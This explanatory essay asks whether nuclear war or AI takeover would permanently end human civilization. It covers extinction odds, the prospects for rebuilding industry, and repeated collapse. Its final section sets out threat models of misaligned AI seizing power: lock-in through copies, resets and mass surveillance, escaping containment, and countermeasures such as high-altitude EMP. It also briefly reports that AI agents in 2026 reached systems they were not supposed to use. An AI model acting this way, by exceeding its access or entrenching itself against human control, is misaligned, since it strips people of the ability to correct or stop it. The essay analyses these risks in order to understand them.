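### What if every group will probably die?

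Rodriguez uses a simple calculation to show how pessimistic someone must be to expect extinction. If there are n groups of survivors, and each has a chance q of dying out whatever happens to the others, then

chance that every group dies out = qⁿ

Suppose 8 million people survived, which is 0.1% of today's population and a hundredth of the number in her second case. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%.

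Larger groups make extinction more likely because a 99% chance of dying out is a much more extreme assumption for 100,000 people than for 10,000. If each group of 100,000 consists of ten towns, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten die out is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The chance that all 80 groups die out is then 1 in 3,000 again. To get 45%, we have to assume that towns in the same group tend to die out together.

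The same thing could happen across the whole world. Suppose there is a 50% chance that conditions give each group of 10,000 a 98.1% chance of dying out, and a 50% chance that they are worse and give each group a 99.9% chance. The average is still 99%. Under the worse conditions, however, all 800 groups die out with probability 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 45%, so the overall chance of extinction is about 22%. That is about 700 times the first answer, only because the groups now share the same uncertain conditions.

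If there is a 5% chance of a single disaster that kills everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

Rodriguez accepts that her calculation would be too optimistic if the groups' fates were linked. A nuclear winter would affect all of them to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be traumatized and distrustful. She expects most violence to stop once there is enough food for those still alive. Several readers doubted this, since people also fight for revenge or because they fear their neighbours will attack first. Some groups might regain access to powerful weapons long before anyone restored governments or treaties. Such fighting could kill enormous numbers of people, but it would have to reach every inhabited region to kill everyone.

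### Places to survive

People's chances of survival would depend most on where they lived. Rodriguez reports that in climate simulations of a war between the US and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere, where the oceans store more heat. She thinks farming would still be possible in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and central Africa.

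Australia looks especially promising. In Xia and colleagues' simulation of a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year is about 24% above normal. This figure includes only the effects of the changed climate, not the loss of imports or the chance that an enemy would attack Australia as an American ally. New Zealand is a less likely target.

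Both countries might face large numbers of refugees. If they arrived by ship faster than farmers could increase production, an island with enough food for its own population might run out. Farmers in the tropics might also lack the right seed. Crops that tolerate cold could probably grow there during a nuclear winter, but they are mostly planted elsewhere, so someone would have to carry the seed thousands of kilometres in time for planting.

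If the world produced only 1,000 kilocalories per person per day and shared them equally, everyone would starve, because an average body uses more than that at rest. If some countries kept enough food for themselves, billions would die, but people in those countries would survive. Export bans would therefore make extinction less likely, even though they would make a famine much deadlier.

Survivors in a refuge would have to feed themselves for years. Antarctica has about 5,000 people in summer, which is more than enough to continue the species, but its research stations import their food. If only one small region remained habitable, a single epidemic, drought or local war could kill the last survivors.

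### Is the risk a few in a trillion?

An estimate from 2024 puts the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 5.9 × 10⁻¹², or roughly 6 in a trillion. It combines a figure based on deaths in past wars, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, with a figure for nuclear war specifically, which is the product of three inputs:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The first input is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. The 4.22% is the chance that the world would then produce too little food for everyone, even if people shared it equally and wasted none at home. The last input is a 1 in 1 million chance that such a shortage would kill everyone.

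The calculation combines the two figures by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An ordinary average would be nearly 50 times higher. The result covers wars of every size, and the 4.22% is low partly because most of those wars involve few warheads. For someone who wants to know what would follow a great-power war, the calculation's last input is the important one.

That input has a weak basis. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies around a 1 in 1 million chance of dying out in any given year. But most of those years are ordinary, so applying the same chance to a worldwide famine assumes that the famine adds no danger. The defence is that people normally produce nearly twice the food they need, so only in a famine would they be as exposed as other mammals usually are. Still, other mammals do not usually lose most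 of their food supply within a year, and a species is presumably much more likely to die out when that happens. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that 150 Tg of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Any estimate this small also needs to account for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose we are 90% sure the calculation is right and the risk is practically zero, but think there is a 10% chance that it has missed something and the true risk is 1 in 100,000. Our overall estimate should then be 1 in 1 million, about 170,000 times the published figure, with nearly all of the risk coming from the possibility that the model is wrong. Models of mortgage investments failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis because they assumed mass defaults were all but impossible.

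A risk near zero can rise much further than it can fall, so the estimate's defender is wrong to answer that unknown factors might equally lower it. The defender also answers that some events really are astronomically unlikely, such as a person growing ten metres tall, but we can be confident about height because we have measured billions of people, and we have never observed a great-power nuclear war.

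One reader took Rodriguez's "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 1 to 10% and thought this too high for a world with 800 million survivors. About as many people were alive in 1750, and the survivors would know far more about farming. The arguments about refuges and the number of survivors support a figure below 1% for a war fought with today's nuclear weapons alone, but not one anywhere near 1 in a trillion.

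### Biological weapons and larger arsenals

A great-power war might involve biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. The Soviet Union worked on diseases that it could spread in an all-out war, and a state facing destruction today might release similar weapons if it had them. Nuclear attacks would also destroy many of the hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories that could contain an epidemic. Little public evidence shows how likely any government would be to release such weapons.

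Rodriguez's third case, with 800,000 survivors, covers such a war. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out, her formula would put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 5,000. If they lived in eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 17%. She regards both 90% and 80% as upper limits for groups of those sizes.

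The survivors might instead be scattered in bands too small to last. Rodriguez calculates that if they were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. That sounds manageable, although her calculation ignores mountains and seas. The bands would also have to want to meet, and people who had just lived through a plague might flee from strangers. But she doubts that thousands of separate groups would all avoid each other for a whole generation.

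The RAND team considered disease a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. A nuclear war could weaken this defence, because hungry people would leave home to look for food, and the islands best able to survive the nuclear winter would attract the most ships.

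Future arsenals could also be deadlier, because today's much richer economies could build far more warheads than the superpowers did in the Cold War. One reader of Rodriguez's work thought most of the extinction risk from war came from a future conflict with millions of nuclear weapons, large stocks of biological weapons and billions of drones that hunted down survivors, even in bunkers.

Drones of that kind would remove one of the main protections people have in a war between states, which is that the attacks eventually stop. The RAND team concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep operating without human help after society collapsed, to kill the people its first attacks missed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that AI systems already in control would not need to hurry, since they could have billions of years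 to finish.

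## Would the survivors rebuild an industrial civilization?

If people survive a nuclear war, whether it is an existential catastrophe depends largely on what they and their descendants can rebuild. Very few people have studied this seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that the question spans history, economics and biology, that no university has a department for it, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a time when their country may no longer exist.

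### How much industry would the war destroy?

The prospects for rebuilding depend greatly on how widely the war stops industry and for how long. Industry might keep running in some countries. It might stop everywhere for only a few decades, so that people who had worked in factories and power stations could help restart them. Or it might stop everywhere for many generations, until nobody alive remembered it. It is not always clear which of these cases a published estimate describes.

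The evidence suggests that industry would most likely survive a nuclear war somewhere. Most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and even a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot would cool the Southern Hemisphere much less. Australian farms also produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, and New Zealand's farms about four times as many as its people eat, counting what goes to exports, animal feed and biofuel, according to the *End Notes* to philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book What We Owe The Future. If the fires put less soot into the upper atmosphere, as the Los Alamos scientists expect, many more countries would keep their farms and factories.

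For industry to stop everywhere, much more would have to go wrong than the war itself. Hunger, refugees and the loss of trade would have to cause every country that was not bombed to collapse. That could happen in a severe nuclear winter, because a factory that cannot import spare parts or fuel may close even if it is 10,000 km from the nearest explosion.

Hiroshima shows how fast people can rebuild with outside help. Estimates of its population before the bomb range from 255,000 to 343,000, and by 1955 it had 357,000 people. The Bank of Japan's branch allowed some withdrawals within days, although fire had destroyed most of the account records and the staff had to take customers at their word. But parts of the city were still in ruins years later. Hiroshima could also draw on the rest of Japan, whereas after a great-power war, any help would come from countries that had just lost their main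 trading partners.

A place can also stay poor for a very long time. The city of Rome had about a million people in the first two centuries AD and did not pass that number again until the 1930s. Humanity recovered much sooner because other cities and countries overtook Rome. Similarly, if Australia or Brazil kept its industry after a nuclear war, the world could regain today's technology even if Europe and North America took centuries to recover.

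### What would the survivors inherit?

Even if a much worse catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million alive, MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%. He points out that the world had only about 80 million people in 2500 BC, so a small population can still have a future. One of his colleagues, Matthew van der Merwe, objected that growing from a low number is different from falling to one. In his notes, MacAskill illustrates the objection with his own body weight. He was healthy at 20 kg when he was six, but he would die if he dropped to 20 kg now.

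The comparison is unfair to the survivors in one respect, because they would inherit things that nobody had in 2500 BC. Rodriguez gives the most detailed account of these in a second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022. It relies heavily on Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization from scratch. When she published the study, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

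Survivors would have plenty of books. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, including 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. What We Owe The Future gives a lower figure for such countries, at least 230,000. Paper rots in damp climates, so Rodriguez also counts 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian to plan a buried microfilm archive of civilization's most important books. They dropped the idea, partly because they expected the libraries of untouched university towns to survive.

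Books do not teach everything. People learn much of medicine, engineering and science by working beside an expert, and small groups tend to lose such skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains this by comparing learning to photocopying. Most pupils turn out slightly worse than their teacher, and only a large group will reliably contain a few who do better. Islanders in Vanuatu once forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and became stranded. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, with the Pantheon still standing in front of them. Rodriguez answers that neither society had modern libraries, which is true, but the skills most at risk are the ones that books convey badly. (Knowledge that a few specialists keep mostly in digital files, such as how to make advanced AI safe, would be especially easy to lose.)

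Farming should be much easier to recover. Many small farmers would probably be among the survivors, and they could grow crops already improved by thousands of years of farming. If they ran out of seed, they could look for more in the world's seed vaults. Dartnell thinks one farm worker could support five other people by rotating crops, using simple machines such as seed drills, and fertilizing with manure, wood ash and bone. Those five people would be free to do other work.

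Even if people lost farming completely, they would probably invent it again. Separate groups began farming in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years of one another, soon after the last glacial period ended and the climate became warm and stable. This is good evidence that inventing farming does not take a rare genius or a lucky accident. The timing also implies that farming needs a stable climate, which is why Rodriguez worries more about long-lasting global warming than about a nuclear winter that clears within 10 or 15 years.

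Old machines would save the survivors a lot of time. The first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor could find one in an abandoned workshop and use it to cut more. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating river generators out of car alternators. The machinist and the civilians lived in an industrial world and knew what they were trying to make, so these examples are most relevant to survivors who still remember industrial society.

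### Would there be a second industrial revolution?

The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so it is harder to say whether it would happen again. By then trade had connected most of the world, and other countries could copy Britain instead of industrializing independently. We should therefore expect only one independent case whether industrialization is easy or difficult.

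Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. Roman coal production, trade and demand for consumer goods all rose around the first century BC. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960 to 1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Other historians think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. What We Owe The Future adds that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industrial technology, and nobody knows whether they would have reached it on their own.

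Rodriguez turns this uncertainty into numbers. Her best guess is that a farming society takes about 10,000 years on average to industrialize. If Britain was very lucky, so that only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialized as early, the average is about 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be because of what they inherited:

| What the survivors inherit | Speed compared with the first time |
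|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the rows gives a speed of about 3 to 90 times the original, so recovery takes 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Most of the gain comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the range is about 0.5 to 9 times, so survivors might take longer than their ancestors did.

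Her figure for hostility to technology is easier to defend. People who blamed machines for the disaster might refuse to rebuild them, but this would prevent an industrial recovery only if every group kept refusing for thousands of years. Any group that rebuilt them would gain better tools and weapons.

To find the chance of recovery, Rodriguez asks whether it would come before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, killed everyone. Her results fit a simple formula for a race between two random events:

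chance of recovery = L ÷ (L + R)

L is the average time until natural extinction and R is the average time until recovery. Our genus, *Homo*, has survived long enough to suggest that L is at least 870,000 years. With R at 30,000 years, near the top of her pessimistic range, the chance of recovery is 870,000 ÷ (870,000 + 30,000), or 97%. Her summary gives a range from 97% to 99.99%.

Her table also contains much lower figures. If we use only the survival record of our species, L could be as low as 14,000 years, and the chance of recovery falls to 14,000 ÷ 44,000, or 32%. That value of L is an extreme lower limit. According to the research she takes it from, L is likely to be at least 87,000 years, which would give a chance of at least 74%.

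The formula assumes that people always recover if they live long enough. If there is a 10% chance that something makes industry permanently impossible, the chance of recovery cannot exceed 90%, however large L is. Rodriguez lists several ways this could happen, including a shortage of something she has not considered and a trap in which hungry farmers are afraid to risk a harvest on new methods.

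Rodriguez's calculation is for people who have gone back to hunting and gathering, which she chose as the most plausible pessimistic case. One reader thought most collapsed societies would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. That sounds too fast for a world without trade, but decades or a few centuries would be reasonable if engineers survived and their machines still worked.

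### Is there enough fuel and metal left?

Britain industrialized with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the most accessible fuel. MacAskill has written that his estimate of a 95% or greater chance of recovery assumes today's remaining resources, and that it would drop below 90% if we used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. On those figures, depletion would at least double the chance of permanent failure, from 5% or less to more than 10%. He therefore counts saving coal for a future recovery as one reason to stop burning it. Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, a review of his book, expects many people to find that reason absurd, or at least too abstract, even if they agree with him about climate change.

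A good deal of surface coal remains. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That is twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. Miners don't need advanced drilling to reach this coal, but they dig it out with enormous machines, and a great-power war would probably devastate the United States. Survivors in New Zealand or South America would need their own deposits of accessible coal, or ships to import it.

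Charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air, could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and more cleanly than coal, and ironmakers used it for centuries, but producing it takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields a tonne of charcoal a year, matching Britain's coal output in 1850 would take about 50 million hectares. That is roughly twice the area of the United Kingdom but little more than 1% of the world's forests. A much smaller world population with regrown forests could produce this much, although it would have to cut and move a vast amount of wood.

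Survivors could also generate electricity from rivers and wind. Someone who understands magnets and copper wire can build a generator, and researchers who fitted one to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average European 40,000, so one windmill would supply about one person's present needs. Dams produce far more, but making steel, brick and cement requires intense heat, which early electrical systems would struggle to provide. A society without coal would therefore probably need charcoal as well as hydropower.

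Survivors could at first get metal more easily than people did in the past, because they could melt down cars and buildings instead of mining and smelting ore. This advantage would fade as metal corroded and recycling wasted some of it. Rodriguez says some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years, while a more pessimistic writer thinks much of our refined metal would corrode into scattered particles within about 500. If each round of recycling lost 5% of the metal, half would be gone after about 13 rounds, or 130 years if people melted everything down once a decade. Scrap would therefore help greatly after a short collapse and much less after one that lasted 1,000 years.

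Some other materials would be scarce from the start. People have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur, which industry uses to make sulfuric acid, so survivors would have to extract sulfur from pyrite, a common mineral. Rubber trees grow only in the tropics. A country could work around any one of these shortages, but a small country without trade would have to solve all of them at once.

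Depletion looks more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it. The evidence for this is good if the recovery is the first and happens in the near future, but it will weaken if people burn the remaining surface coal.

### Would the population grow back?

Parfit assumed that the surviving 1% would recover, and most later writers have also assumed that their numbers would grow back. Two papers in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* challenge this. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, in *Depopulation and Longtermism*, and Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that populations don't automatically grow as rapidly as they have in the last few centuries. Geruso and Spears add that technical progress depends on population, because new ideas come from people. A disaster that killed most of humanity might then leave a population that stayed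 small and stopped advancing.

Small differences in birth rates have large effects over centuries. If a population of 3 billion survivors grew by 1% a year, it would pass 8 billion within a century. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, only about 20 million people would remain after 1,000 years.

Rodriguez expects the surviving population to grow. Much of the rise in life expectancy from about 35 years in 1800 to over 70 today came from simple measures that survivors could keep using, such as latrines, soap, and a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea. But she mostly explains why fewer people would die, whereas Geruso and Spears worry that people may not have enough children. Europe's population recovered after the Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of its people, but families then usually had many children, so that recovery does not settle the matter either.

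A better reply is that survivors would not all behave alike. Suppose 1% of the 3 billion survivors belonged to communities that kept growing by 1% a year while everyone else declined. Those 30 million people would have more than 4 billion descendants after 500 years, if each generation kept the same customs and had enough land. The population would stay low for ever only if every group had few children or each growing group changed its ways before it became large. That is possible, since birth rates have fallen in very different societies. But those societies were getting richer and sending more children to school, and a collapse would reverse both trends.

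Low birth rates would shrink the population even without a war, so the war would not cause all of the loss. It would make the decline start from a much smaller population, before humanity had found other ways to keep technology advancing.

Population size matters less for progress during recovery than after it. People rebuilding today's technology can mostly copy existing inventions, and 8 million people with libraries could copy a great deal. They would still struggle with products such as computer chips, which need many specialized suppliers and a large market. To go beyond today's level, they would need new ideas, which a small population would produce slowly.

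### What if civilization collapses more than once?

A civilization that recovers from one nuclear war could fight another. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out three models of this possibility, each treating history as a series of moves between stages, such as pre-industrial, industrial, and a "time of perils" in which people have weapons that could destroy civilization but no self-sustaining settlements on other planets. The simplest model gives every civilization the same chances of moving between stages. The second worsens the chances after each collapse because earlier societies have used up the best resources. The third follows the time of perils year by year, so even a recession affects the result. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.2%, a recession that delays progress by ten years adds about two percentage points to the total risk.

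A later version of the second model uses this formula for the chance that the *k*th civilization gets through the dangerous period:

chance of success = (1 − c)^(N × g^(k − 1))

Here c is the annual risk of collapse, N is the number of years the first civilization needs to become safe, and each new civilization takes g times as long as the last. If the dangerous period began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, we have about 40 years left, while a rebuilt civilization would face the whole period again.

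| Civilization | Success if c = 0.1% | Success if c = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, with 40 years left | 96% | 89% |
| The next, no slower (g = 1) | 89% | 70% |
| The next, 1.4 times slower | 84% | 60% |
| The next, 4 times slower | 62% | 24% |
| The next, 16 times slower | 15% | 0.3% |

If the next civilization is only 1.4 times slower, most of the drop comes from having to live through the dangerous years again. Scarce resources account for most of it only when g is large. Nobody has measured g, and the model's author admits that it is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. The formula also assumes the same annual risk for a society that develops 16 times more slowly, although such a society might build dangerous weapons more slowly too.

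Even people who are pessimistic about resources expect some to be left for a first recovery. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that the next civilization would probably still have coal, but that phosphorus reserves might run out around the second or third. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. The possibility of repeated collapse is therefore a reason to consider nuclear war worse than a temporary setback, but it gives little reason to expect the first recovery to fail.

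### How Toby Ord reached his estimate

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next 100 years includes the possibility that survivors never rebuild. He has since explained his working assumption, which he also used for several other risks. He took civilizational collapse to be about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but gave survivors a 90% chance of recovery. If x is the chance of direct extinction, then

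total = x + (10x × 10%) = x + x = 2x

The total is 0.1%, so x is 0.05% and the chance of collapse is 0.5%. Extinction and failed recovery each contribute half of the total, so including collapse doubled his estimate.

If all the danger comes from full-scale wars, to which he gave about a 5% chance over the same period, his numbers imply that such a war has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing collapse. The chance of permanence, u, is then 1% plus a tenth of the chance that recovery fails:

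| Chance of recovery after collapse | u for a full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 1.5% |
| 90% (Ord) | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |

The 10% chance of collapse matters as much as the chance of recovery. If half of all full-scale wars would bring down civilization everywhere, u would be 6% even with Ord's 90% recovery rate. Ord's 10% estimate fits the evidence that industry would probably survive somewhere, but it could be too low if the nuclear winter were severe.

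Ord says he left out the ways nuclear war increases other dangers. He gives the example that being on the brink of war could raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe even if nobody fired a weapon. A critic asked him whether a recovered civilization with fewer resources would spend longer in the dangerous period and be less likely to survive it. Ord replied that he had mainly considered whether having fewer resources would make it harder for civilization to re-emerge, and that he still expected the second time to be easier and faster.

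The critic answered that old blueprints would take people only as far as our current technology, and that many of our designs depend on materials such as cheap plastic. This is a fair objection to assuming that a rebuilt civilization would be as safe as ours. Ord's 90% does not address it, because that figure is an estimate only of the chance of recovery. He also meant his figures to be rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that their purpose is to "show the right order of magnitude".

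## Is a misaligned AI takeover irreversible?

After a nuclear war, hunger, cold and lost skills would make rebuilding harder, but nobody would be trying to stop the survivors unless a victorious regime ruled over them. The soot would eventually fall out of the air, and if the survivors failed to rebuild, their descendants could try again a century later. After a successful AI takeover, people would face an opponent at least as capable as they are. The AI would also have a reason to keep them weak, since people who regained power might switch it off or change its goals.

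Many human rulers have had the means and the motive to stay in power and lost it anyway. Anyone arguing that an AI takeover would be irreversible therefore needs a reason to think that AI systems could hold power for much longer than people ever have.

### How power could last for a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mainly consider institutions that people set up deliberately, using AI systems that do what the founders want.

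Such an institution would first have to remember its goals exactly. Written laws leave gaps, and we cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, the founders could store a whole artificial mind that had spent years learning how to apply their goals to difficult cases. Their successors could restart it whenever a new question came up.

Digital storage can keep such a mind almost free of errors. The simplest method is to store several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of going wrong between checks. The majority will then be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in 3 million with seven. Engineers have more efficient methods, but these also assume that errors are largely independent. A meteor could destroy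 every copy in a computer at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many parts of the world.

An institution can remember its goal and still fail to act on it. Human rulers have to rely on officials and soldiers who also want other things. AGI could replace those people, but AI systems that learn from experience might slowly change their goals, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts, and see whether they agree. It could frequently reset its other AI systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and test them in simulated crises. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy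 and technology.

The institution would also have to avoid whatever brought down earlier rulers. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four common causes of instability and why AGI might remove them:

| Cause | Example | What could change with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies |
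| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that fail |
| New technologies and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The ruler would be too far ahead for a new idea to make a rival stronger |
| Revolt | Soldiers or officials join a coup, or fail to stop one | Loyal AI systems would do the work of soldiers and officials |

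Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that an immortal dictator who still needed human generals would not last much longer than a mortal one, so most of the extra stability would have to come from no longer needing people's help.

Natural disasters would pose little threat to the AI systems. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly by darkening the sky, as a nuclear winter would. AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running until the sky cleared.

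Preventing revolt could be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme method of assigning each person a loyal AI system that watches them all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After another decade at those rates, the surveillance would cost roughly $2 trillion to $120 trillion a year. The institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly need to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping to parts of space it did not control.

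### Would the same be true of misaligned AI?

The argument depends on demanding conditions. AI systems must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and they must reliably pursue the institution's goals. The institution must want to stay in power and, for at least a time, face nobody able to challenge its military or economic strength. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that the institution could store its goals and defend against outside threats, but less sure that AI systems' goals would never drift. Their main worry about outside threats is hacking, because an attack on a highly centralized world might do damage everywhere at once. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilization could achieve that by not changing at all.

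They argue that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They also decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, saying only that if people fail to solve AI alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world.

Applying their argument to those systems is therefore an inference, and some parts apply better than others. Misaligned AI systems could copy themselves, store the copies in many places and do without human soldiers. But they would have their own alignment problem. If people could not build advanced AI that shared their goals, the AI systems that overthrew them might not be able to build more advanced successors that shared theirs. They could avoid the problem by relying on exact copies and never building anything smarter, but this would be safe only if they had no rivals, because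 a rival that built smarter systems might defeat them.

Several AI systems with different goals might also take power together and then come into conflict. People might benefit, for example if one side wanted their help, or they might die in the fighting. More importantly, a takeover could be permanent for humanity even if no AI ruler lasted long, because one AI system could replace another a hundred times without people regaining control. Keeping people out of power for a million years is much easier than keeping one set of goals in power for that long.

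It would still be hard for an AI ruler to stay in power forever. If it has a constant 0.1% chance each year of losing control to people, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and of lasting 10,000 years about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below 1 in a million. If people were still alive when the ruler fell, they could recover, and the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe by Shulman and Thornley's definition.

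But the risk would probably not stay constant. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to make itself more secure. Suppose the annual risk begins at 1%, ten times higher than before, but halves every 50 years. The total risk over all future time is then limited, and the ruler has just under a 50% chance of never losing control. Whether a takeover is permanent therefore depends less on how secure the AI systems are when they seize power than on whether they can keep improving their security.

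### Failed and partial takeovers

All of this assumes that the takeover succeeds. If AI systems tried and failed, or gained control of only a few companies, networks or countries, they would not have the unchallenged power that the lock-in argument requires.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divide losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. A "strict" loss of control, such as one that causes human extinction, is as severe and permanent as possible. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on a chart of severity and persistence, using economic damage as a rough measure of both.

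They left permanent disempowerment out of their categories because they considered it too uncertain for their method. This is a serious gap when asking whether a takeover is irreversible, because people who live under AI rule forever have neither gone extinct nor contained the AI.

Official definitions differ on permanence too. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report defines it as having no clear path back. An official using the EU's meaning could therefore accurately say that people can recover from a loss of control, even though that would probably be false under the report's definition.

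P and u, the chance of permanence, must be based on the same events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems make a serious attempt at a takeover this century, that people would defeat 60% of attempts, and that three quarters of successful attempts would never be reversed. If we count every attempt, P is 10% and u is 30%. If we count only successes, P is 4% and u is 75%. Either way, the chance of a permanent takeover is 3%. Multiplying 10% by 75% would give 7.5%, which is too high because the 10% includes attempts that fail and the 75% applies only to those that succeed.

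There is some evidence that people can recover from small losses of control. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached computer systems they were not supposed to use, and people found and contained the agents. This is weak evidence about a takeover, because people still controlled the electricity, computers and factories the agents depended on.

A failed attempt would not end the danger either. If each of 20 serious attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of success should fall if people learn from each failure, as they did after early aircraft accidents, but it might rise if each new attempt involved more capable AI. Stix and colleagues think society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because even well-aligned systems can malfunction. In their view, once AI systems have enough access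 and ability to cause a disaster, people will have to hold them back indefinitely.

### Could people fight back?

People's chances of stopping a misaligned AI would depend on how far it had spread before they tried. Early on, an operator might be able to cut the power to one data centre. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes a much later stage, when the AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a large scale, and can survive without human maintenance. The paper examines three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

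The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Near its peak strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna 1 centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would have to wait an unknown time between explosions while the atmosphere recovered.

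Even if the pulses worked, they might hurt people more than the AI. They could wreck power grids and communications that people needed, while the AI restored itself from backups or used shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate, which could start a great-power nuclear war.

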